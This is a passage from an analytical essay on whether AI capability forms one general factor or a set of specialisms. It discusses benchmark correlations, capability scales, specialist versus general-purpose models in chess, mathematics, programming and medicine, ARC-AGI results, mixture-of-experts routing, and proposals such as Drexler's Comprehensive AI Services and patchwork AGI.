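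Krakauer also looked for specialisation beneath the general factor by subtracting the first component from the five benchmarks and correlating what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average over all ten was −0.24. Krakauer concludes that knowledge trades off against coding, and that school arithmetic trades off against competition mathematics. But the subtraction alone produces negative correlations. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the component, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average score. Each model's remainders then add up to about zero. Because the models all have nearly the same total, as the perfect specialists did, the same formula applies and gives an average correlation of about −1/(5 − 1) = −0.25.

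The average is therefore no evidence of a trade-off. The pairs that stayed positive, competition mathematics with advanced science (0.59) and school arithmetic with programming (0.53), are more informative. They suggest that the models differ in more than overall quality, though the sample is only 19 models.

### One ability, or many that improve together

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that the first component of a larger and more varied set of benchmarks accounts for about half of the variance. The post offers two explanations for this strong common component. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, but they pay to improve them all because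 customers want models that do many things.

The second explanation sounds less natural, but it works. Suppose three companies each sell a bundle of a hundred unrelated specialists as one product. The richest company can afford a machine that scores 90 for every task, the next a machine that scores 70, and the poorest a machine that scores 50. There is no general factor among the individual machines. Across the three products, however, every pair of tasks correlates at 1, solely because a richer company buys better machines for every task, from translation to chess.

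A general-purpose model in a contingent world would be much like one of these bundles. It might cover a huge number of tasks, but its makers would have had to work on each one separately, and it would have no particular advantage on a task they hadn't thought of. In a deep world, the model would already have some ability at such a task.

Epoch AI's second component is mild evidence for the contingent explanation. It gives positive weights to benchmarks in which a model operates a computer or does simulated office work, and negative weights to some tests of vision and to very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest scores on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and agents, and its models had become outstanding at those but not at advanced mathematics.

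The component is only borderline significant, and many of the scores behind it are estimates based on the results of similar models, used to fill gaps in the data. The component also doesn't rule out a large shared ability. A company could raise all scores by training a better model and then raise coding scores further with special data, which would produce one large component and one small one.

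Epoch AI notes that developers are investing heavily in training exercises for particular industries. This shows that developers value specialised data, but not how widely the resulting abilities transfer. The investment would be odd if ability at one task transferred freely to all the others, but the exercises might also be worth buying because what a model learns from them carries over widely.

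The history of AI includes examples of both narrow and broad capability, as Epoch AI points out. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and useless at everything else. But language models trained only to predict the next word of fairly unfiltered web text soon did well at many language tasks that specialised models had dominated.

The success of language models would be hard to explain if developers had to work separately on every skill. But web text contains translations, summaries and answered questions, so the training data may have included examples of many of these tasks without anyone planning it. The models' success is therefore good evidence that broad training produces broad ability, but weaker evidence that skill at one task, such as programming, carries over to a distant one, such as interpreting a scan.

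The evidence is consistent with machine capability being partly one quantity and partly several. The positive correlations that remain after adjusting for date and size suggest that models have a good deal in common beyond being new or large, and the early success of language models shows that developers don't need to work on every skill separately. The difference between Claude and its rivals shows that developers can also improve some skills more than others. It is still unknown how much of the common factor comes from shared ability and how much from shared spending.

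Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks that can't have been in their training data, and checking whether the results follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the training data contained. A new customs form might look unusual to a clerk but closely resemble thousands of documents in that data. Epoch AI thinks that developers could keep improving scores on every benchmark even in a contingent world, as long as they can keep paying for data and computing power. Coverage would then keep growing, but developers would have to pay for each task they added.

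### Whether a unit of capability means anything

A single dimension could describe the models well without anyone being able to measure distances along it, and Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that nobody can. A claim that AI progress is speeding up, or that one model was a bigger advance than another, requires a scale on which every unit stands for the same amount of capability. Temperature scales have equal units, so the step from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius is half as large as the step from 100 to 120, and is still half as large when both are converted to Fahrenheit. Test scores don't have equal units; for example, if one pupil gets six out of ten on a mathematics test and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but few people would say 50% better.

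Epoch AI says that its index is linear, so going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. Lewis replies that the equal steps come from the S-shaped logistic curve, which Epoch AI chose by convention. With a slope of 1, this curve makes the step from 27% to 50% worth one unit and the step from 50% to 88% worth two. A different curve would give different distances, and the scores can't be used to determine which curve is right. When Epoch AI's researchers replaced the logistic curve with a straight line that stops at 0 and 100%, the fit was practically the same (0.868, compared with 0.864, where 1 is perfect).

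Lewis makes a similar point about the length of the tasks that a model can finish. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a person would need for tasks that a model has an even chance of completing. The estimate was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to minutes, that one update would have added more capability than the whole previous history of computing. Lewis finds this absurd and suggests that the time people need rises very steeply with a task's difficulty, so steady progress in ability looks explosive when measured in minutes.

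The choice of benchmarks can also distort the scale. The index appears to accelerate in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Benchmark makers were then producing many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which those models are especially good at. Lewis calculates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about one and a half times as sharply as earlier ones. He thinks this change may explain some of the apparent acceleration, but considers the evidence far from conclusive.

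The objection largely doesn't change the order of the models. The index correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the same models, and Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks already uses ranks, so the positive manifold doesn't depend on the disputed units. Coverage is also unaffected, because it only compares scores on the same task. But the objection casts doubt on any statement about how far the machines still have to go, such as that they are 80% of the way to human capability. Lewis prefers concrete indicators where they exist, and regards economic ones as the least bad summary. A related post, *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, also recommends following particular milestones over combining them into one number.

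Lewis also doubts that one scale can measure both people and machines. Human brains resemble one another, and so do language models, which is why one scale can fit each group. If people took the models' benchmarks and the models took IQ tests, the common factor would be much weaker, though still present. Lewis imagines a bat scientist who finds that humans have "astonishing vision, but atrocious biosonar". In the study by Haznitrama and colleagues, only two of the ten models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, tended to struggle with the same versions of the tests as people did. The other eight often had the opposite relative strengths and weaknesses.

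### Profiles in place of one number

One remedy is to use several scales. Alongside the general index, Epoch AI publishes separate ones for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, so that a model may have a score of 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. It is also possible to build the separate abilities into the formula. With two of them, it becomes

score = σ(a₁C₁ + a₂C₂ − d),

where C₁ and C₂ are the model's two abilities, a₁ and a₂ are the weights that a benchmark gives them, and d sets the benchmark's difficulty. Suppose that C₁ is skill at visual puzzles and C₂ is scientific knowledge. A person has values of 2 and −2, and a model has −2 and 2. On a benchmark that uses only the first ability, with a weight of 1 and d equal to 0, the person scores 88% and the model 12%. On a benchmark that uses only the second, the scores are reversed. The formula with a single C could never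 produce this result, because it has to put the same test-taker first both times.

Adding dimensions always makes it easier to fit the known scores, but each dimension takes enough data to estimate, and most models have been tested on only a minority of the benchmarks. A formula with one dimension for every task fits perfectly but summarises nothing, because it reproduces the table of scores used to determine coverage. For a group of perfect specialists, no description is much shorter than that table.

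*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, uses a profile of abilities to define AGI. It takes the broad abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, adapts the tests psychologists use to measure them in people, and combines the results into an "AGI Score" from 0 to 100%. Only 100% counts as AGI. The paper finds that the AI systems of 2025 were narrower overall than a well-educated adult but far better at some specific tasks. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, they did well in areas that depend on knowledge but had critical deficits elsewhere, most prominently in storing long-term memories.

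The total score can hide such a gap. Suppose, for simplicity, that the score is the average of ten abilities. A model that is perfect at nine of them but can't form any lasting memory gets 90%, the same as a model that reaches 90% in all ten. The second might do a clerk's job tolerably, while the first would have to relearn the same forms every day. Hendrycks and colleagues set the threshold at 100% so that strength in one ability can't compensate for the absence of another.

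To meet the definition, an AI must have every ability on a carefully chosen list. This is very different from whether the abilities correlate, which can only be measured across many machines. Ten specialists, one for each ability, could in principle pass the separate tests between them, if "an AI" may consist of ten machines. But the list includes fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. A machine trained only on one family of puzzles might pass the test for fluid reasoning without having the ability, and a machine that really had it would be much less specialised than the other nine.

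## Specialised systems against general-purpose models

A collection of specialised systems is worth having only if they do their own tasks better or more cheaply than a single general-purpose model. Goldfeder and colleagues, who regard human intelligence as specialised, expect specialists to stay ahead. So far, specialists still win easily at chess, but general-purpose models have overtaken them in mathematics and programming.

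### Why specialists might win

Goldfeder and colleagues base their case for specialisation on limited resources. A network has a finite number of parameters, and its makers have finite data and computing power, so whatever goes into one task isn't available for another. They compare this with ecology, where an animal with traits for many habitats never has the ideal combination for any of them. They reason that if performance at a task can be improved, a system that concentrates on it will usually gain more than one that also has to cover unrelated tasks. In their example, the AI that folds proteins shouldn't be the one that folds laundry. They also invoke the No Free Lunch theorem, but it gives specialists no advantage on real tasks.

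Training a model on one task can also make it worse at another, which is called *negative transfer*. Training adjusts each parameter in the direction that reduces the model's errors on the current examples. If a higher value reduces errors on proteins and a lower one reduces errors on laundry, the adjustments partly cancel. Suppose a model has a single parameter w, its error on proteins is (w − 1)², and its error on laundry is (w + 1)². Two separate models could be trained to w = 1 for proteins and w = −1 for laundry, each with no error. A single model trained to minimise the sum of the two errors, 2w² + 2, would end up with w = 0 and an error of 1 on each task.

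A second parameter would remove the conflict, because the machine could then use one parameter for each task. Negative transfer should therefore be worst when a network is small for the work it has to do. Goldfeder and colleagues allow for this when they say that a combined model will not match a protein specialist "unless it internally recovers specialization", for example by sending different inputs to different parts of the network. This exception makes their prediction hard to refute, because they could say that any general model that beat a specialist had specialists inside it.

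The argument also compares machines with equal resources, which real competitors rarely have. Millions of customers share the cost of a general-purpose model, so its developer can spend far more than the maker of a translation machine can. A developer that devotes 1% of a billion-dollar budget to translation still spends ten million dollars on it.

### Why generalists might win

Tasks often share structure, and a model that learns the structure from one task can use it in another. This helps most when examples of the second task are scarce. Suppose translating well depends on a single number, and a machine for Galician has only four examples to learn it from. Each example shows the right number plus a random error with a variance of 1. The average of the four has an expected squared error of 0.25.

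Portuguese is closely related to Galician and has so many examples that its number is practically certain. If the right numbers for the two languages differ by 0.3, a machine that simply uses the Portuguese number for Galician has a squared error of 0.3² = 0.09 and beats the Galician specialist. If they differ by 1, the squared error is 1, and borrowing does harm. In general, with n examples whose errors have a variance of σ², and a difference of d between the two tasks, borrowing helps when

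d² < σ²/n.

So the generalist does better when tasks are similar and data are scarce, and the specialist when tasks are unusual and data are plentiful. With a hundred Galician examples, the specialist's expected squared error falls to 0.01, which is lower than the generalist's in both cases. But a general model can use both sources, starting from the Portuguese number and correcting it with whatever Galician examples there are.

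Microsoft first trained its weather model Aurora, published in *Nature* in 2025, on more than a million hours of varied weather and climate data, then trained it further on air pollution, for which records are much scarcer. Aurora matched or beat the established pollution forecasts on 74% of the quantities tested. It is a generalist only within its own science and can't, for example, translate or play chess.

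### The bitter lesson

Advocates of general-purpose models often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error. It argues that researchers have repeatedly made the mistake of building their own understanding of a task into their machines. This knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a simpler method that can use more computing power overtakes the one the researchers preferred, which is why Sutton calls the lesson bitter.

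Sutton gives four examples. Many chess researchers wanted programs that understood the game as people do, but Deep Blue relied on massive search. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later, along with learning by self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems with built-in knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. In vision, neural networks that learn from examples replaced programs that looked for edges and simple shapes. According to Sutton, search and learning are the two methods that seem to keep improving however much computing power becomes available.

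Goldfeder and colleagues say they accept all this. They write that as computing power grows, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts their shapes, but that the system will still benefit from working only on proteins. Chess engines fit this description. Stockfish, the leading one, used to judge positions by rules that its programmers had written. They added a neural network in 2020 and removed the last of the rules in 2023, but Stockfish still plays only chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero used one learning method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but trained a separate network for each.

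All four of Sutton's examples of the bitter lesson ended with a specialised machine, so the lesson is about general *methods*. It favours general-purpose *models* only if they can make use of more computing power than specialised ones can. A chess engine can generate new games indefinitely by playing itself. But a system that translates Galician soon runs out of text to learn from, and extra computing power then helps it little unless it can also learn from other languages.

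### Games

Chess ratings use the Elo scale, which is based on players' results against one another. A player rated d points below an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) of the available game points, or about 9% for a gap of 400 and 1% for a gap of 800.

*LLMs vs Traditional Chess Engines* (2026), a survey on a personal website, rates Stockfish 17.1 at 3,653. On chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a leaderboard for language models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 1,996 points after 61 games, which put it eleventh. Claude Fable 5.2 had 1,867 after only 11 games. The engine and the language models are rated on different scales, so the gap of more than 1,600 points is only a rough guide. But even if the true gap were half as large, Astra's expected score would be less than one point in a hundred games.

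General models have nevertheless improved quickly. *LLM CHESS* (December 2025) found that only one of the models it rated, a version of OpenAI's o3, was better than the average chess.com player, who is rated about 611.

Training seems to matter more here than the type of network. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) describes a language model trained on chess games that reached an estimated rating of 2,630, stronger than most grandmasters. The general-purpose GPT-3.5 Turbo was rated about 1,750. Both are language models, so the difference probably comes from what they were trained on, which supports the argument for specialisation.

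Queen, a model that Princeton researchers released in October 2026, combines the two kinds of system. A network from the engine Leela Chess Zero evaluates the position, and a small language model turns that evaluation into a move and an explanation in words. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports a rating of 2,987 for the engine's network and 2,697 for Queen. At that difference, Queen would be expected to score about 16% of the points against its own engine, though the engine can't explain its moves. Without the engine, the language model's rating was 514, and it lost all 32 of its games. This is weak evidence about language models in general, because Queen's had learned to rely on the engine.

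### Mathematics and programming

In July 2024, two DeepMind systems attempted the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 worked only on geometry. Together they solved four problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language. The systems took up to three days on some problems, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. Both systems were specialised, although each included a language model.

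A year later, an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six Olympiad problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both were general-purpose language models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit. Google had given its model extra training in proving theorems and some general hints about Olympiad problems, so its entry was somewhat specialised. The general models did better than the previous year's specialised systems without human translators or extra days, although the problems were different.

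The research results of 2026 came from general-purpose models too. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines. The same model finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The Claude family of models, which clerks use to draft letters, also helped Levent Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

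Programming allows a closer comparison, because OpenAI tested a specialised model against both the general model it came from and a later general model. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, OpenAI trained its general model o1 further in programming to make o1-ioi. Engineers also wrote a strategy in which o1-ioi produced about 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, and other software grouped the programs that behaved alike and chose up to 50 to submit. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares the models' ratings on Codeforces, a programming contest website that uses a scale similar to Elo.

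| Model | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 (general) | 1,673 |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1,807 |
| o1-ioi, extra training and hand-written strategy | 2,214 |
| o3 (later, general) | 2,724 |

Specialisation added 541 points to o1's score, but the next general model, o3, scored 510 points higher than the specialised system, o1-ioi. On the Olympiad problems, o1-ioi scored 213 points, about the middle of the field. With the same limit of 50 submissions and no hand-written strategy, o3 scored 396, above the gold threshold of about 360. It had also learned to write a slow but simple program and use it to check the answers of a faster one.

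This closely matches the pattern Sutton describes, in which human knowledge helps for a while but more computation eventually works better. But o3 also had much more training than o1, including training in programming. The comparison therefore shows that a specialist's lead can disappear within months, but not that a specialist with the same training as o3 would have lost.

### Biology and medicine

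AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its chain of amino acids and from similar chains in other species. In a 2020 contest for such programs, its median accuracy score was 92 out of 100. The broader AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. It has less geometry built into it than AlphaFold 2, yet it was more accurate than tools designed only for fitting drugs to proteins, or only for combinations of proteins with DNA or RNA.

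A broader machine with less built-in knowledge therefore beat several narrower ones, as the argument from shared structure predicts, since all these molecules obey the same chemistry. AlphaFold still supports the narrower claim that a machine for predicting protein structures doesn't need to know about unrelated tasks such as laundry. Its developers compared it with other structure-prediction programs, so the results don't show how a large general-purpose model would do after training on the same data.

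Medicine has cleaner comparisons, because developers have trained general models further on medical texts, and researchers can test both versions. In November 2024, Daniel Jeong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested several such pairs, choosing the best instructions for each model separately. When the models saw three worked examples before each question, the medical version was significantly better in only 12% of the comparisons, significantly worse in 38%, and tied with the general model in the other half.

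Google had more success in 2025 with MedGemma, a medical version of its general model Gemma 3. The 27-billion-parameter MedGemma answered 88% of the questions in a medical exam correctly, compared with 75% for a Gemma 3 of the same size. The 4-billion-parameter versions scored 64% and 51% respectively. DeepSeek R1, a much larger general model, scored up to three points more than the larger MedGemma, but Google estimated that it cost about ten times as much to run.

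### ARC-AGI and the blurred line

Chollet designed his visual puzzles so that stored knowledge would be of little help, but specialised systems have done well on them too. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with only 75 million parameters that solved about 76% of a public set of the original puzzles. Its developers built the two-dimensional layout of the grids into the model, then trained it from scratch and generated its answers in a little over four hours on one chip. But it solved only about 17% of the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. GPT-6.2 Astra solved 98.5% of the original puzzles and 95.8% of the harder ones, according to results from the benchmark's organiser, the ARC Prize Foundation, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The two models were not tested on exactly the same puzzles, but that can't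 explain why the small model's score fell so much more on the harder ones.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple video games without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the score for each level is

(human actions ÷ AI actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1. A model that needs 20 actions where a person needs 10 therefore gets 25%. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%.

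An early experiment showed that specialised help can fail on an unfamiliar task. Claude Opus 4.6 was given a hand-crafted *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test, for example by describing the board and passing on the model's moves. The model scored 97.1% on a game the harness's developers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, using a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. In the standard harness it scored 70.3%, and the test cost about $24,200 to run, compared with $4,100 in the adapted one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the difference to what the model retains between moves. In the standard harness, it retains only the notes it writes. The adapted harness also preserves its hidden reasoning and summarises long histories.

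OpenAI had found that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without these two settings, had to work out each game again after every move and eventually forgot its first moves. The settings raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, so the lower score had understated the model's capability.

The adapted harness suits one company's models but contains nothing about the games, so the 100% is not a specialist's score in the way that the 97.1% on a known game was. Chollet likewise rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that all of a company's customers can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. But ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should also be able to solve the games in the standard harness, and Astra still falls short of that.

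The distinction between specialised and general-purpose systems is even less clear when the model can write programs. A third harness let GPT-6 Astra run its own code, and the model built new tools for each game. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote one program to find a route, one to handle combat, one to predict the patrols and one to check its predictions against what happened. Each program is a specialised system, and most would be useless in another game. Unlike Kilov's archipelago, the model can make a new specialist when a new task appears.

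ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the entries in its annual contest as purpose-built. But the Tufa Labs entry that won the first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize was a small language model that played by writing and running code, so this purpose-built system relied on a fairly general model. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs went on to win the 2026 contest with a score of 72.56%.

These games are still much tidier than most work. ARC Prize notes that they have fixed rules and definite goals, and it doesn't call GPT-6 Astra an AGI. But Astra does adapt within those limits. With the adapted harness, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

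### Whether a general model has specialists inside

The exception that Goldfeder and colleagues make for specialisation within a network has a well-known example, the *mixture-of-experts* model. Some of its layers contain many small networks, or "experts". A *router*, the component that decides which expert receives a given input, sends each token (a word or part of a word) to only a few of them. For an input x, the output of the layer is

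y = Σ gᵢ(x)Eᵢ(x),

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(x) is the weight that the router gives it. Most of the weights are zero, so the computer can skip those experts. Mixtral, which the French company Mistral AI released in 2023, has eight experts in each layer and uses two for each token. It has about 47 billion parameters, but only about 13 billion of them work on any one token.

Goldfeder and his co-authors see such routing as an admission that a uniform network can't do everything well. Efficiency explains it at least as well, because routing lets developers add parameters without adding much computation per token. That would be worth doing even if every expert learned much the same things.

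The evidence on what the experts learn is mixed. Mistral's researchers found no obvious experts in particular subjects, since texts on biology and philosophy used much the same ones. They found clearer patterns in form, such as the spaces at the start of a line of computer code. But researchers at the Allen Institute for AI found stronger specialisation in their 2024 model OLMoE, which has 64 smaller experts per layer. Some handled code or scientific papers far more often than chance would predict.

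The training method partly explains why specialisation is often weak. Without a correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, which then improve and receive even more. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, which makes the router less likely to send a whole page of code to one expert in code.

Even a sharply specialised expert is very different from a chess engine. It is one step in one layer and can't take in a question or return an answer. Every token also passes through parts of the network that all the experts share. Mixtral uses two of eight experts in each of its 32 layers, which gives 28 possible pairs per layer and 28³², or about 2 × 10⁴⁶, possible routes for each token. A model of this kind resembles Thomson's thousand small abilities, which combine differently for each test, more than it resembles the office's three machines. If these experts are the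 specialists inside a general model, their existence doesn't suggest that separately built specialists would do as well.

### Which tasks favour which kind

An exact scoring rule helps specialists in chess, because an engine can play itself millions of times and learn from every result. Mathematics and programming also have exact scoring, through proof checkers and test cases, yet general models won there. Chess differs because the task never changes and an engine can examine millions of positions in less time than a language model takes to write a sentence. Olympiad problems are new every year and draw on a wide range of ideas, so breadth is more useful.

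Unusual data also favours specialists. Web text is so different from the shapes of proteins that d, as used in the Galician example, is large and borrowing helps little. This advantage is less secure than the engine's, because a developer can add the unusual data to a general model's training whenever enough customers would pay for it.

Cost per use is the most durable reason to build a specialist. Epoch AI cites Cursor's Tab as a specialised model that remained prominent after general models had taken over most language tasks. Tab suggests the next piece of code as a programmer types, so it has to respond almost instantly and very often. But the saving can disappear as general models get cheaper. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winner of the 2025 contest solved 24% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at about 20 cents each. According to figures Mowshowitz quotes, the general-purpose GPT-6.2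 Sol solved 85.8% a year later at 13 cents each.

A specialised system also has to save enough money to cover the cost of building it. One that costs $50,000 to build and saves five cents per use breaks even after a million uses. A bank that reads a million cheques a month would recover the money in a month, but an office with forty customs forms to read would save two dollars.

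## What joining specialists into one system requires

A cheap specialist saves the office money only if it gets the right jobs, and so far the manager has had to assign them. A collection of specialists that matched human generality would have to assign jobs itself. The most detailed proposal for such a collection dates from 2019, when nearly all AI systems were still specialists.

### Services that make new services

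*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) calls the proposal Comprehensive AI Services. Its author, K. Eric Drexler, is an engineer best known for his ideas about nanotechnology, and was then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Each service is a system that does a bounded task, such as translating a document or recognising speech. A growing set of services would together have general intelligence, so nobody would need to build one machine with every ability. In his *Book Review* of the report, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) compares this with physical machines. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, but people built the car, the crane and the gun separately and got better results.

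Drexler relies on one service for adaptation, the development of new services. He splits it into smaller tasks, including interpreting a request, asking for clarification, suggesting a design, building and testing it, and upgrading it as users respond. When the customs authority introduces a new form, this service would produce a machine that fills it in, and the other services wouldn't need to learn anything. A translation system in daily use, for example, doesn't need to contain the apparatus that trained it. Chollet's measure rates how efficiently a system learns, so each finished service would score zero, but the collection might score well.

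Drexler also sketches how a system could match each request to a service. The system describes every task and every service by a list of numbers, chosen so that similar tasks get similar lists. Suppose there are only two numbers, one for how much form-reading a task involves and one for how much translation. An invoice reader is at (1, 0), a page translator at (0, 1) and a Portuguese customs form at (0.8, 0.6). A common measure of closeness multiplies the corresponding numbers and adds the results, which gives 0.8 for the form and the invoice reader, and 0.6 for the form and the translator. If the system requires at least 0.9, neither machine qualifies, and the form goes to a service that trains new machines, perhaps starting from the invoice reader. As a further fallback, Drexler includes broader services that carry out AI research, which take more time and resources.

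Finding the specialist that most closely matches a description of the task is easy. Drexler cites a search method that finds the hundred nearest entries among more than ten million in milliseconds, and that the retailer Alibaba has used to recommend products from a catalogue of billions. Describing the task correctly is harder. A form that looks like an invoice may require knowledge of customs law, and a system can't detect that by measuring how closely the form resembles other pages.

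Drexler concludes that "broad, extensible, integrated" services would already be general artificial intelligence. The three adjectives correspond closely to coverage, adaptation and integration, and a collection with all three would meet most of a sceptic's demands. His reason for expecting such a collection is less convincing. He assumes that advances in AI will let machines take over all human tasks step by step. Because AI research consists of human tasks, he infers that machines will take that over too, including the development of new services. The inference is valid, but anyone who doubts that specialists can match human generality will doubt the assumption. In 2019 Drexler himself expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time. Until that changes, the collection needs people's help to adapt, much as the world's aircraft did.

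### Objections to separate services

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the proposal with Drexler several times, broadly agrees in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that services could replace people in most mentally demanding jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI. But he doubts that separate services would remain competitive, partly because many tasks don't divide cleanly. To write his comments, for example, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. This impression drew on conversations, essays and general knowledge, and it changed as he wrote. He can't see how a service that understood the ideas would pass them to a service that wrote essays.

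Ngo also points out that people use the same few mental faculties for most of what they do. Office tasks such as translating, proofreading and filling in forms all require English. If a thousand services need the same ability, training one system that has it is cheaper than training each service in it separately. A system that could also pick up new tasks quickly would be cheaper still, because nobody would have to retrain it, and Ngo says it would then be an AGI of the usual kind.

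The history of language models has largely supported him, and Drexler accepted part of the point in 2023. Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but GPT-4 could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He granted that this considerably weakened his argument that one broad system would be more complicated than many narrow ones, though it did not destroy it. He kept the idea of services because developers still adapt general models to particular jobs with extra training and instructions. Many of these services are the same general model in different roles. That may be a sensible way to organise work, but the breadth now comes from the general model rather than from joining narrow parts.

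Alexander raises the problem of tasks with few past examples, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack. People facing such a task rely on common sense acquired from thousands of different activities. Drexler answers that a system with broad knowledge and the ability to reason across subjects and learn as it works could still be a service. Almost anything could count as a service by that standard, and the generality of the whole collection would come from that one system.

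*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, is about "tool AI", which answers questions and leaves people to act on the answers. It argues that systems that act for themselves will win customers because people slow tool AI down. If people account for a share h of the time a job takes, even infinitely fast machines can speed it up by a factor of at most 1/h. When the manager's reading and forwarding takes half the time, the office can never work more than twice as fast. People can also make the results worse. In contests where human players used chess engines as advisers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong square.

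Gwern adds that a system that can act can also learn better, because it can choose which data to study, how long to compute and which outside tools to use. Drexler's collection could contain separate services for choosing data or allocating computing time, so this counts less against him than it seems to. Gwern gives the office a reason to replace the manager, but doesn't say whether the replacement should be one machine or many.

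### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev and colleagues revived Drexler's idea for language-model agents. In their patchwork AGI, each agent would hand the work it does badly to other agents. The agents' skills differ partly because of training and partly because of scaffolding, the software around a model that supplies its instructions, tools and order of steps. Scaffolding for legal work makes an agent better at that work and may make it worse at everything else, so developers who start from the same model can end up with different specialists. Nobody would have to plan the whole system. General capability could accumulate slowly as agents gained skills, or arrive suddenly if somebody introduced a better orchestrator for agents already in use.

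The economic argument for a patchwork is that the best models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough. Even if the best models became much cheaper, specialists might remain slightly cheaper. The network's speed of growth would depend on the cost of connecting the agents, which is why Tomašev and colleagues stress shared standards.

The savings from using specialists may soon become too small to drive this process. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen at least fivefold a year since 2023. At that rate, a task that costs a dollar today will cost four cents in two years, and a specialist at half the price will save two cents. A business with many different small jobs might prefer to pay the extra two cents rather than choose between agents.

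Tomašev and colleagues propose recognising a patchwork AGI by whether the network routinely solves tasks that none of its members could solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general. They suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities, and whether stable clusters form within the network. The first requirement is easy to meet. The office's linking program meets it with a single Portuguese message, since neither the speech machine nor the page machine could have produced the English text alone. The test therefore depends mostly on breadth, and they don't specify how much is enough.

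The test also depends on how weak the members are, and the paper's figures on that are out of date. It says most models can't complete software tasks that would take a person three hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about four times that long, and Genewein and colleagues mention a 2026 project in which AI translated half a million lines of code into another programming language in less than two weeks. The agents in the financial-report example differ mainly in their tools, and a developer can now give all of those tools to one general-purpose agent. As single agents improve, fewer tasks will require a group, so the sign could become rarer even as machines become more capable.

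The paper describes the mature form of this economy as one in which people mainly do "orchestration and verification", which is a manager's work. A network that relied on people for this work might be very productive, but it would lack integration. Elsewhere the paper allows for machines that set the objectives and coordinate the work themselves, which raises the question of what such a machine would have to know.

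### Whether the orchestrator has to be general

Ngo suspected that it would have to know a great deal. Even with plenty of capable modules, he wrote, combining them to do well at new tasks seems to require a broad understanding of the world. Spelled out, the argument is a regress:

1. To complete an unfamiliar job, a collection has to recognise what the job is, divide it up, assign the parts and judge the results.
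2. To do this for any job that a person could do, it has to understand jobs of every kind.
3. No narrow specialist has that understanding.
4. So the orchestrator must have it, and the generality that was supposed to come from joining the specialists was in one of the parts all along.

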